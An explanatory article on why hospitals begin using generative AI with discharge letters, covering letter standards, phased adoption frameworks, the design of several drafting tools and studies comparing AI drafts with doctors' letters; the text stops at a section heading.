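# Why hospitals start generative AI with discharge letters rather than clinical decisions

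## The proposal to begin with paperwork

When a patient leaves hospital, the hospital sends a discharge letter to the doctor who takes over the care, usually a general practitioner (GP). American and British hospitals call it a discharge summary. In the past few years, some hospitals have begun to let generative AI, software that produces new text or images, write the first draft. For medical paperwork, this software is almost always a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes a reply to the text a user enters. Many researchers and hospital managers think hospitals should start with this use and wait before using the technology for advice on diagnosis and treatment.

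### What the letter holds, and why it is often late

The content of the discharge letter is fairly settled. The standard for NHS hospitals is *Transfer of Care*, which the Professional Record Standards Body drew up and NHS England took over in January 2026. It has 22 sections. Six are mandatory: the patient's details, the GP practice, the diagnoses, a clinical summary, allergies, and the name of the person who filled in the letter. Ten more are required where the information exists, including the reason for admission and the plan with any actions for other staff. Test results and medications are optional. The American rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), is much shorter. The letter must give the outcome of the stay, where the patient went and the arrangements for follow-up, and the hospital has thirty days to complete the record.

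Suppose a woman of 78 spends six days in hospital with pneumonia. Her discharge letter should name the diagnosis and summarise what happened during the stay, which doctors call the hospital course. It should also include the smaller details her GP will act on. The ward stopped one of her blood pressure tablets because her kidneys were not working well, and someone has to decide when to restart it. One blood test result had not come back when she went home. An X-ray showed a shadow that needs to be checked again in six weeks. If the letter leaves out the shadow, the GP has no reason to check for it.

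*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* reports that junior staff write most of these letters and that the quality varies. PRSB expects the electronic health record, the hospital's digital file on a patient, to supply diagnoses, procedures, medications and results, while the writer adds the clinical summary, the plan and the requested actions. Ordinary software can copy a list of medicines into the letter, but someone still has to write the prose. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) describes summarizing the hospital course as an increasingly onerous part of the job.

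Discharge letters often go out late. *The Discharge Dilemma* (Walkin and Hanna, 2026) examined 611 discharges from the children's wards at Basildon Hospital in England between June and September 2025. Only 46.6% of the letters went out within 24 hours, and 505 were outstanding, some from 2024. Staff were short at nights and weekends and put the children first, and the doctors rotated often. Doctors also finished some letters on time that were never sent, because a mandatory field was blank or the computer system caused problems. By the summer of 2026 the department was sending 80% within 24 hours, using reminders, a troubleshooting guide and a weekly session for letters. It cleared the backlog by dividing the last 336 letters among 49 clinicians. Faster drafting would have helped with some of these delays, but not with letters stuck in the system. Basildon is a bad case but not an isolated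 one. At the Royal Devon and Exeter Hospital, *Improving the Timeliness of Discharge Summary Communication* (Glover, Wright and colleagues, 2022) found that 12,965 of 57,367 letters missed a target of two working days.

Letters that do arrive may be incomplete. *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital* covers 240 letters and 2,520 medicines. The letters included 91.7% of the requested details, but only 27 letters (11.3%) had all of them. The fields that the hospital's software fills in automatically were among the most complete. A copied list cannot explain why medicines were changed, and one GP in *Designing a tool ensuring older patients the right medication* asked for that explanation: "If there have been changes in medication, we need to know why." Walkin and Hanna cite research on adults that links poor discharge communication to medication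 errors, missed follow-up and readmission.

### Administrative and clinical uses

The proposal to start with paperwork depends on a distinction between administrative and clinical uses. In an administrative use, a model documents, sorts or passes on what staff already know about a patient. For example, it might draft a discharge letter, assign billing codes to a hospital stay or write up a recorded consultation. In a clinical use, a model suggests or decides a diagnosis, a treatment or the urgency of a case. It might propose a diagnosis from symptoms and blood results, recommend a drug or rank the people waiting in an emergency department.

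Products fall at different points between the administrative and clinical ends. Coding is nearest the administrative end, because a wrong code mostly costs somebody money. Letter drafting is close by, but another doctor will treat a patient based on the letter. Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, started near letter drafting but are moving toward the clinical end. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* describes a scribe released in February 2026 by Epic, which has 42% of the American hospital market for electronic records. The scribe drafts the note and also queues up orders based on the conversation. Patient chatbots are hard to place as a group, since one may book an appointment and another may tell a man with chest pain whether to go to hospital. Diagnostic advice is at the clinical end by definition.

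Experts differ on whether discharge letters are a clinical use of AI. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to introducing language models safely, classes discharge documents as administrative or documentation tasks, separate from decision support. But Feske-Kirby, Shojania and McGaffigan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, written for the American Institute for Healthcare Improvement, treat documentation support, including letters, as one of three clinical applications, and reserve "non-clinical" for uses such as billing and research. Their classification fits the argument, made more forcefully by critics of starting with paperwork, that deciding what goes into a letter is already a clinical judgement.

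### The five phases

The most detailed version of the proposal comes from Australia. *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Scott, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), a review in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, sets out five phases for hospitals and clinics to work through.

| Phase | Aim | Uses it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relieve clerical work | Ambient scribes, summaries of a patient's record, discharge letters, clearer consent forms |
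| 2 | Run the service more efficiently | Rosters, scheduling, coding, triage and bed management, radiology and pathology reporting |
| 3 | Improve quality and safety | Finding adverse events in records, analysing incidents, audit |
| 4 | Support clinical decisions | Retrieving medical evidence, suggesting diagnoses, matching therapies to patients |
| 5 | Help lay people directly | Symptom checkers, advice chatbots, self-management of chronic illness |

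Scott and colleagues order the phases by five criteria. From phase 1 to phase 5, the risk to patients, the complexity of the task and the effort of putting the tool in place rise, while the maturity of the technology and the evidence for its safety and effectiveness fall. They would also require stronger evidence in later phases. Tools in phases 1 and 2 might need only observational studies or checks after launch, whereas phases 4 and 5 would call for pragmatic clinical trials, which are run under ordinary working conditions.

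Discharge letters are in phase 1 because they do well on all five counts, at least on the evidence in the review. Doctors write them slowly and make mistakes, and the letters reach their readers late. A model can have a draft ready when the patient leaves. The review cites early studies in which such drafts compared well with junior doctors' letters and senior doctors spent a third less time supervising complex cases.

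A task can rank well on one criterion and poorly on another, and some of the phase placements reflect this. Triage is in phase 2, one step below the analysis of past incidents, even though a triage mistake, unlike a clumsy incident report, can hurt someone within the hour. The review drew on 42 review articles about clinical decision making and 16 about documentation, so a shortage of literature does not explain the low rank of decision support. The review instead cites uneven methods and few real-world deployments. It appeared in December 2025, but its literature search ended on 31 August 2024, so its ranking by technical maturity is a judgement on models from mid-2024 or earlier. Of the five criteria, technical maturity is the most likely to have changed since.

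Other reviewers agree with Scott and colleagues about letters. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, which covers intensive care, puts them in its lowest-risk tier. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, which covers the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment, rates drafting documents and summarising cases as "minimal patient safety risk". However, it puts looking up guidelines in the same tier, whereas Scott and colleagues delay the retrieval of medical evidence until phase 4.

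### Three premises

Underneath these rankings lie three premises:

1. Administrative tools face lighter regulation than clinical ones.
2. Drafting a letter is technically easier than giving medical advice.
3. Errors in a draft do less harm, because a clinician reviews it before it goes out.

The legal premise depends on the use a maker intends for its product. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this intended use determines how medical device rules apply in Europe and the United States, and that companies have sold a range of documentation tools without approval as devices. Scott and colleagues report that Australia's regulator exempts tools that offer only documentation or administrative help.

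The technical premise is that the facts for a discharge letter are already in the record, so the model has to find and condense them, whereas a diagnosis goes beyond what anyone has yet written down.

The premise about harm depends on a clinician editing the model's draft and taking responsibility for the final version. The case for starting with letters relies on this premise more than on the others, because a wrong dose in an unread letter is as dangerous as one in a treatment recommendation. The premise also needs more support than it usually gets, because doctors can review and reject diagnostic suggestions too. Review favours letters only if checking a letter against the record is easier than checking a diagnosis against the patient, or if doctors do it more reliably.

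### Why letters rather than other paperwork

Discharge letters are attractive compared with other hospital documents partly because their source text already exists. An AI scribe needs a microphone in the room and often the patient's consent, whereas a letter-drafting tool works from notes, results and prescriptions that staff have entered.

The work is also frequent and disliked. April Liang, a hospital doctor quoted in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, says a single letter takes 15 to 30 minutes. Basildon's children's department admits 130 to 200 medical patients a month, which at her rate would mean 32 to 100 hours of writing, though children's letters may well be quicker. When Stanford tested a drafting tool on a 24-bed unit in August 2025, the 11 doctors there received a draft for each patient by email every morning. They were free to ignore the drafts, but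 they used them. "There was so much demand," said François Grolleau, one of the researchers.

At Basildon, the responsible doctor already completes and authorises each letter before it goes to the GP. A hospital that introduces a drafting tool therefore does not need to create a new check, but it has to hope that the existing one still works when the doctor is given text that is already written.

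Some hospital leaders also favour starting with administrative tasks because staff can learn to handle language models there. Keith Morse, chief medical informatics officer at Stanford Medicine Children's Health, told Arnett, of the trade magazine *24×7*, that this should happen before anyone talks about using the models to spot sepsis or suggest the next blood test. In the same article, Francisco Rodriguez Campos of ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, also advises starting with lower-risk uses, but his example is summarising what is already on the hospital's public website. He counts uses that need access to clinical records as higher risk. By that test a discharge letter would not come first, because the model has to read the record of the whole stay.

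### What hospitals adopted first

In the United States, where the survey evidence is best, most hospitals began with paperwork, but they started with visit notes rather than discharge letters. In *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025) asked 43 non-profit health systems in autumn 2024 about their progress with 37 uses of AI. Ambient scribes, which draft visit notes, were the only use that all of them had at least begun to develop or pilot, and 26 had deployed them in at least some areas. The closest use to writing discharge letters was summarising inpatient records. Of the 42 systems that answered, 30 were developing or piloting it, three had deployed it in limited areas and none had deployed it fully.

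The same survey suggests that hospitals began with paperwork for generative AI in particular, not for AI in general. Some 90% had deployed AI for reading medical images and about two thirds for early warning of sepsis, both clinical uses. These tools had been in development for much longer than the scribes, and many of them predict or classify without generating text. Among health systems working on documentation tools, 53% reported a high degree of success, compared with 19% for diagnosis.

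Newer figures show the same order. *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports a poll of 120 American health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights. Note-taking led with 68%, followed by tools that improve clinical documentation (43%), then coding and draft replies to patients (36% each). The results did not list discharge letters separately. In Europe, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a general-purpose assistant in one university hospital's record system that doctors could use for any request. In a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, summarising, finding information and drafting notes made up over 70% of requests, and the pattern held after the hospital opened the tool to everyone.

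Individual doctors are adopting AI in a less orderly way than their employers. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% of doctors used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024, and 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12%. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, which rose from 13% to 39% and which Scott and colleagues place in phase 4.

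Electronic health record systems are starting to include tools that draft discharge letters. Stanford kept its own drafting tool running for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 because its record supplier was about to release a similar one.

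## How a language model drafts a discharge letter

The language model in a drafting tool starts with no information about the patient, so other software has to copy text from the electronic health record into the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes its reply. Much of the tool therefore consists of steps around the model: choosing and ordering notes, adding instructions, collecting the reply and showing it to a doctor. Hospitals have arranged these steps quite differently, and the arrangement affects which mistakes reach the doctor.

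### One prompt over all the notes

The simplest method is to send the model information about the whole stay in a single request. Epic's Drafted Hospital Course tool works this way. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at the University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands. The tool gathers notes of certain fixed types, each labelled with its author, role and date, and puts them in chronological order. It adds basic details about the patient, the main problem, the problem list and coded events. It does not collect laboratory results, vital signs, scan findings or operation details separately, so the model receives a potassium level only if someone typed it into a note.

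The text then goes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model selected by Epic and hosted on Microsoft's cloud. The model accepts up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the text usually fits in one request. Epic wrote the prompt and keeps the wording secret. In outline, it describes the readers and the layout, and tells the model to favour clinically relevant events over routine ones and not to infer anything beyond the notes. Every department uses the same prompt, and the hospital can't change the prompt or the model. Epic's tool also fixes the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, at 0. The same notes should then give much the same draft, though the Groningen team generated each draft only once and so did not test this.

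The model writes the hospital course in Dutch. For the study, the team switched off editing to judge the raw output, and their raters scored it about level with doctors' letters overall. In routine use, the text appears in the record as a draft that the doctor must review and edit.

The drafts were short and varied little in length, averaging 124 words and ranging from 68 to 176, whereas the doctors' versions ran from 40 to 966. Some of the doctors' variation is surely personal style, but three weeks of complications need more words than a night's observation. Among the 20 drafts that scored worst for completeness, half lacked parts of the clinical course, which the tool is meant to write, and nine lacked parts of the management plan.

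### A template built with doctors

Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, put more work into choosing the notes and writing the prompt (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*). The team first watched resident doctors write letters and recorded which documents they opened, in what order, and what they took from each. The useful documents were admission notes, ward round notes, specialist reviews, operation notes and results. After a first round of testing, the team dropped some nursing notes and entries from board rounds, the short staff meetings about each patient's progress.

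Software removed formatting codes and stock phrases from the remaining notes and joined them in the order staff had created them. Some records were still too long for the model, a version of GPT-4, so the software split each of these into five overlapping pieces. The model then deleted repeated information from each piece without changing the wording or order.

The prompt covered two sections of the NHS letter, the clinical summary and the plan with requested actions. It followed national guidance on their content and included an instruction to write abbreviations out in full, along with four examples of notes paired with a good letter. Doctors and data scientists revised it in three rounds, using 43 hospital stays for development and keeping nine back for a final test.

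After the first round, the doctors would have signed 23 of 43 drafts and refused 20. In the second round they refused only seven of 39, but the second form had a new answer, "yes, with minor changes", which they chose for 11 drafts. The share they would sign unchanged hardly moved, from 53% to 54%. Readability clearly improved. On the nine unseen stays, doctors would have signed three drafts unchanged and five after minor changes, and refused one. Nine stays with one rater each are too few to estimate how often a ward would get a bad draft.

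Microsoft's default content filter blocked some prompts because it classed their language as violent, and the team had to set up its own filter. Hospital notes describe assaults and injuries, so a filter designed for the general public suits them poorly.

### Quotes first

NHS England's prototype, Safe Summarisation, divides the writing into smaller jobs. NHS England describes it in *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of test reports from a programme run by the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices. A clinician picks a patient from a list of admissions and asks for a summary. A first set of model calls then copies verbatim quotes for each of four sections: what the patient reported, what staff found, their assessment, and the plan.

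Ordinary software compares each quote with the notes, character by character, and the match fails if the model made up the quote. A second set of calls writes each section from its quotes, under instructions that forbid new diagnoses, and the models can then criticise and correct their own work. A separate call criticises the result, and the tool produces a list of points for the user to check. The clinician sees the summary, the list and the notes together, then decides whether to accept each section, send it for editing or have a clinician rewrite it from scratch.

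The string match is the most dependable of these checks because it doesn't use a language model. The result is not yet a letter. Its four parts do not correspond to the 22 sections of the NHS standard, so somebody has to move the content across.

| | Epic tool in Groningen | Imperial template | Safe Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | Fixed note types, problem list, coded events | Notes that doctors use for letters, without some nursing and board-round notes | Clinical notes from the stay |
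| Work for the model | Usually one request, secret prompt | One request with a template and four examples | Separate calls for quotes, sections and critique |
| Result | Hospital course | Clinical summary; plan and requested actions | Four-part summary; points to check |
| Check without a model | None reported | None reported | String match of quotes |
| Tested on | 292 real stays | 52 real stays | Synthetic notes only |

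### One admission, step by step

The notes below are for the 78-year-old woman with pneumonia from the previous section. The case is invented, and in a real run the model might pick other quotes.

| Day | Note |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78F, 3/7 cough and fever. CXR: R lower zone consolidation. Creat 168, baseline 90. Hold ramipril. Start IV antibiotics. |
| 2 | L lower zone pneumonia, improving. Radiology: ?lesion behind consolidation, repeat CXR 6/52. |
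| 3 | No fever. Mycoplasma serology sent. |
| 5 | Creat 112. Oral antibiotics from today. Seen by PT, safe with frame. |
| 6 | Well. Home today, 2/7 antibiotics left. |

Doctors write 3/7 for three days and 6/52 for six weeks. CXR is a chest X-ray, and creatinine ("creat") is a blood measure of how well the kidneys work. Ramipril is her blood pressure tablet, PT is the physiotherapist, and the serology is a blood test for a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The quote-first design might turn these notes into this:

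| Section | Quotes | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "3/7 cough and fever" | Three days of cough and fever. |
| Objective | "R lower zone consolidation"; "Creat 168, baseline 90"; "Creat 112"; "Seen by PT, safe with frame" | X-ray showed consolidation in the right lower lung. Creatinine was 168 on admission (usual level 90) and 112 on day 5. Safe walking with a frame, per physiotherapist. |
| Assessment | "L lower zone pneumonia, improving" | Left-sided pneumonia, improving. |
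| Plan | "Hold ramipril"; "repeat CXR 6/52"; "Home today, 2/7 antibiotics left" | Ramipril on hold. Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks. Two more days of antibiotics. |

Two points to check might come with it:

- The notes place the pneumonia on the right on day 1 and on the left on day 2.
- Ramipril stopped on day 1, and no later note covers restarting it.

Every quote passes the string match, including the one that wrongly names the left lung. That mistake shows up in the critique only because another note contradicts it. If the doctor on day 1 had also written "L", the letter would have gone out with the wrong lung. The ramipril point is useful because it prompts the doctor to supply a decision nobody had recorded.

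Three other problems go undetected. The draft omits the blood test from day 3, which a string match cannot catch because it checks only the quotes that the model picked. The plan includes the X-ray but not the reason for it, so the GP may take it for a routine check that the pneumonia has cleared, when the radiologist was worried about a lesion. The draft also gives two creatinine values without a diagnosis. Most doctors would write "acute kidney injury", but no note contains those words, and the instructions forbid new diagnoses to keep the model from inventing illnesses.

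### What the safeguards catch

Designers have worked hardest to reduce invented content, and extra passes over the text do seem to help. In the MHRA collection, TORTUS, a British maker of an AI scribe, reports that its hallucination filter cut the share of passages that fell outside the tool's intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in synthetic consultations, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones.

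Omissions are harder to control. NHS England ran the same notes through Safe Summarisation 500 times and had a language model grade the results. The score for whether the notes supported each sentence was always at its maximum, but the score for completeness varied widely. The grader was the version of Anthropic's Claude that the tool used by default, and nobody had calibrated it, so some of the variation may come from the grader. NHS England found this measure inadequate and built another. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer, such as what the GP has to do. A model answers each question once from the notes and once from the summary, and software compares the two answers. One question is about unresolved issues at discharge, which would have exposed the missing blood test above. So far NHS England uses this to test the tool, and doctors do not see the results for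 each draft.

When Stanford's doctors reported missing information in their drafts, epocrates, a medical reference service, traced much of it to laboratory and pathology data stored in the record but outside the notes. A direct feed would fix that, but the model could still introduce errors if it wrote out the numbers itself. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that a model at a group of hospitals in Taiwan sometimes gave an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Stricter prompts and a nurse's review did not reduce the risk enough for the developers, so the system now shows vital signs directly and uses the model only for the prose. The same approach would suit the results and medicines in a discharge letter.

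A draft's contents also depend on when the tool writes it. According to TechTarget, Stanford's tool ran every night. It wrote a first version from the admission history and the latest note, revised it against the notes in time order, and added citations. A draft that a doctor opened at noon therefore lacked the morning's events. Safe Summarisation drafts on request, so it can include more recent events, but a letter drafted before the patient goes home can't include test results that arrive later.

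The model also lacks information that nobody wrote down. Carenzo and colleagues found that doctors seldom record that they have finished a task, so the model has to infer which tasks remain, and that specialists' telephone advice is often missing from the notes. In nine of 37 second-round stays and three of the nine test stays, the reviewing doctor said the notes did not contain enough information to finish the letter without asking the treating team. Carenzo and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Ando and colleagues, in which 39% of discharge letter content came from outside the record. Where the kidney and heart teams had written conflicting plans, the model sometimes failed to combine them into one.

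Yuksel reports that a doctor in a Brussels hospital flagged a hallucination because the model had written that the team was considering palliative care. The team was considering it, but no note mentioned it.

The string match can't catch a misread abbreviation, because the quote is correct and the model makes its mistake when expanding it. "PT" can mean physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a clotting test) or simply the patient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an advice tool in African primary care, reports a worse case, in which the model read "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. An instruction to spell out abbreviations, like Imperial's, makes such errors easier for a doctor to spot but also gives the model more chances to make them.

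The length of the record is becoming less of an obstacle when summarising a single stay. NHS England expects its inputs to stay under 10,000 tokens, but its notes are synthetic, and some of Imperial's real records exceeded 128,000. Older tools took in less. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an Epic summariser in San Diego that could handle 8,192 tokens, input and output together, and so worked from a handful of selected notes. More recently, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a brief summary of a preprint, another Epic tool used on average 5.8% of the available notes across seven hospitals, which doctors reading a fluent summary would have no reason to suspect.

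Even a careful choice of notes can go wrong, and a full record can also mislead the model. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes a design in which the model first picks the relevant notes and then writes the summary. With plain instructions, the model attributed events from earlier illnesses to the current visit, so the researchers had to add examples to the prompt.

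### Why drafting is easier than advising

Drafting a discharge letter is easier for a model than advising on treatment because the model works from a fixed source. In Groningen, it could not look up anything beyond the text in its prompt, whereas a diagnostic tool has to draw on medical knowledge from its training.

The output is also easier to check than a diagnosis. At Stanford, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, split summaries into single claims and used software to check each one against the patient's record. They estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. The summaries were responses to chat requests, and some covered years of a patient's history, so letters about a single stay may contain fewer errors. The error rates are not reassuring, but they could be calculated within weeks from the record alone,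 whereas the right answer to a diagnostic question may take months to emerge and sometimes never does.

Finally, the instructions call for no new inference, but the model still has to choose what to include, which weakens the argument that the task is easy. A six-day stay produces far more text than a GP will read, and the choice depends on what the next doctor will need to know. The shadow on the X-ray belongs in the letter because it could be cancer. The model has to pick it out from dozens of normal findings, and leaving it out has the same effect as a clinical decision that it does not matter.

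According to epocrates, some of the details missing from Stanford's drafts were ones the model had not treated as important. NHS England observes in the MHRA collection that experienced clinicians often disagree about which details are essential, so there may be no agreed standard for checking the model's selection. It also found that small changes to the prompt affect what the model selects. Summaries were more complete when the prompt opened by describing the model as a senior consultant, and more readable when it described the model as an administrative assistant. In Groningen, the hospital's own doctors cannot read the prompt that tells the model what counts as relevant.

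### The vendor's cloud or the hospital's own machines

All of these designs need a computer that can run a large model. Groningen rents that capacity through Epic, along with the model and the prompt. The hospital has little to build, but it cannot choose the model. Microsoft and Epic staff cannot review what goes in or comes out. Stanford took a middle course, using 18 models from several companies through its own secure cloud. Its software picks a model based on the record's length and splits records that are too long for any of them.

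Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, the hospital with the palliative care episode, runs the model itself. According to Yuksel, its server cost $400,000, has eight Nvidia H200 processors, and also handles automated coding and research. The model is Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The server handles about two requests a second, far more than the hospital expects to need. Patient data never leave the building's network, which simplifies data protection. Only the search through the hospital's own procedures and guidelines uses Microsoft's cloud.

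The Belgian tool is a general-purpose assistant with no dedicated letter function. It adds up to 20 signed documents from the patient's file to each question, in time order, with a limit of 50,000 characters, roughly a tenth of what GPT-4o accepts. Clinicians can also bring in recent letters, consultations and scan reports from other care providers in Brussels. Every answer comes with a list of the documents it is based on. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 doctors, nurses and students held 14,910 conversations with the tool, about a fifth of them for writing notes. The deployment shows that a hospital can run such a system and that staff will use it, but the researchers did not measure time saved or the quality of the writing, so it is unknown how its drafts compare with Epic's.

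Few hospitals will spend $400,000, but Yuksel estimates that smaller models could handle much of this work on hardware costing under $50,000. Lausanne University Hospital, which is not allowed to send patient data to cloud services, tried smaller models. According to *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, its researchers used only downloadable models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, at most about a tenth the size of the Belgian model.

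A hospital that runs the model also has to monitor it. The Brussels hospital asked users to rate the answers. They rated 5.8% of them during the pilot but less than 1% after the hospital-wide launch, and the researchers now suggest checking random samples of conversations or having a second model look for unsafe answers.

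## How the drafts compare with letters written by doctors

Researchers evaluate machine drafts by asking doctors to judge them against letters that other doctors wrote. Teams in San Francisco, Groningen and London have done this under test conditions, and a team in Munich collected ratings during daily work. The drafts were rated anywhere from well above the doctors' letters to somewhat below them, and differences in study design explain much of that range.

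### How researchers build a comparison

These studies rely on human readers because automatic scoring works poorly. The common automatic measures count the words and phrases that a draft shares with a reference text. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, found that those scores had little relation to the doctors' ratings. Another measure, which turns each text into numbers meant to capture its meaning, gave a high similarity score to the draft and the doctor's letter, but it also gave a high score to letters about two unrelated patients.

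The readers should not know who wrote which letter. This precaution, called blinding, is hard to maintain because the two kinds of letter look different. Doctors in San Francisco used more abbreviations, and their letters had more gaps where privacy software had removed identifying details. In Groningen, the drafts were all about the same length. Mehri and colleagues cite an earlier study by their own group in which clinicians identified most of the machine-written letters. Readers may mark these letters down because they distrust machine-written text, or up because they like tidy prose.

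Researchers also have to decide whether to pair the letters. In a paired study, readers see a draft and a doctor's letter about the same stay, so differences between patients cannot explain a difference in scores. An unpaired study uses one letter per stay. This is closer to how a GP reads a letter, without a second version to compare, but it needs more letters and two similar groups of patients.

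Most teams ask readers to rate qualities such as completeness from 1 to 5. Some also have readers list the errors and sort them into omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations. In the letter for the woman with pneumonia from the earlier sections, leaving out the shadow on the X-ray would be an omission, asking for the repeat X-ray in six months instead of six weeks would be an inaccuracy, and mentioning an appointment that appears nowhere in her record would be a hallucination.

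Readers may then score each error for the harm it could do. The San Francisco team adapted a scale from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, on which 0 means no harm, 1 distress or inconvenience, 2 extra treatment, 3 temporary harm, 4 permanent harm and 7 death. The scores are guesses about what could happen, and an average can hide a serious error. If 99 errors score 0 and one scores 7, the average is 0.07.

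A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that drafts are as good as doctors' letters, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. A noninferiority test is stricter. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of quality they would accept. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, and readers approve 70% of doctors' letters and 68% of drafts. The researchers then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences that would fit the data. If it runs from 7 points worse to 3 points better, the drafts pass, because even the worst plausible result is within the margin. If it runs from 14 points worse to 10 points better, they fail, although the measured gap is still 2 points.

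The London team used a noninferiority test. The San Francisco and Groningen teams tested only for a difference, though the Groningen team had decided beforehand to treat scores as equivalent if they differed by less than 2 points out of 15.

### Equal overall, but less complete

The San Francisco team randomly selected 100 stays from the hospital's general medical service. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the narrative part of each discharge letter from the notes. The readers were 22 senior doctors, of whom 14 work in hospital, three in primary care and five in nursing facilities. Four of them read each pair of narratives, one written by the model and one by a doctor.

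The drafts scored 3.67 out of 5 for overall quality and the doctors' letters 3.77, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The readers had no clear preference. They found the drafts more concise (4.01 against 3.70) and slightly more coherent, but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13).

Groningen's results look much the same. Eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of letters from 16 departments, giving up to 5 points each for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Two clinicians read each pair. The median draft scored 4.5 for completeness and 5.0 for conciseness, while the median doctor's letter scored 5.0 for completeness and 4.5 for conciseness. Both scored 5.0 for correctness and 14 out of 15 in total.

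That tie depends on adding the three marks together, so a draft that loses half a point for an omission can regain it by being short. A GP would not treat the two as equal, because an overlong letter wastes a minute, whereas one that leaves out the shadow on the X-ray could delay a cancer diagnosis. The Groningen marks also bunched near the maximum, which Mehri and colleagues acknowledge may have hidden smaller differences.

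The gap was wider when the two Groningen readers had to answer yes or no to whether they would trust each letter for routine clinical use. Both answered yes for 95.5% of the doctors' letters and 85.3% of the drafts. Both answered no for nine drafts and none of the doctors' letters.

Some of this distrust may be a reaction to style, since none of the readers had used the tool before and some probably recognised its writing. But a hospital considering the tool would want to know what was wrong with those nine drafts, and the average scores don't show that.

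### Fewer inventions, more gaps

Early worries about machine-written letters centred on hallucinations, and the early evidence supported them. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 emergency department visits in San Francisco. The model received one doctor's note per visit and a four-sentence prompt that told it to add nothing. Of its summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out something relevant and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Only a third had no errors, compared with a tenth of those from the previous model, GPT-3.5.

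Nearly a third of GPT-4's hallucinations occurred because the hospital had used privacy software to blank out parts of the notes. In 15 places, the model filled a blank with a guess. One of these guesses was the most dangerous error in the study. The summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. A tool on a ward reads notes without blanks, so this kind of mistake should be rare there.

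Another group of hallucinations were mistakes that could easily happen on a ward. In 11 cases, GPT-4 described specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. A patient might wait weeks for an appointment that did not exist, and a GP who read the letter would see no reason to make a referral.

The later study of hospital stays at the same university gives a better idea of what changed. It again used notes with blanks, but with a newer model and whole stays instead of single notes. Two hospital doctors checked each pair of letters against all the notes and listed the errors. After a training round on two cases, eight reviewers had to train again.

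| Average errors per letter, San Francisco | Drafts | Doctors' letters |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The drafts contained no more hallucinations than the doctors' letters. Some of the doctors' "hallucinations" were probably true facts that nobody had written down, such as the palliative care discussion in Brussels. The drafts had twice as many omissions, which fits their low scores for comprehensiveness.

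Most of the extra errors were minor. Over 100 letters, the drafts had about 109 more errors than the doctors' letters, but only one more that readers thought could cause permanent harm (six against five). Ten of those 11 serious errors were omissions. Errors in the drafts and the doctors' letters were about equally harmful on average, scoring 1.35 and 1.34 out of 7. When readers scored each letter as a whole, the drafts did worse, at 0.84 against 0.36, perhaps because small faults add up. Both figures are below 1, the score for mild distress or inconvenience.

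Harm scores depend heavily on who gives them. In the emergency department study, one senior doctor scored every error. One summary left out a concern about a paracetamol overdose, which can destroy the liver, and the doctor scored that omission below the level for permanent harm. Staff may already have dealt with the overdose, but another doctor might still have scored the omission higher.

The Groningen readers reported no hallucinations, but they did not have the patients' records. They could notice a claim that made no medical sense or contradicted the other letter, but would have missed a plausible invention.

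Newer tools use better models, selected notes, section templates and, in some cases, source checks. Stanford's drafting tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model two years newer than the GPT-4 version used in the emergency department test. TechTarget reports that the tool's summaries had a low potential for harm. These changes reduce invented content more than they reduce omissions.

### Where the doctors' letters did worse

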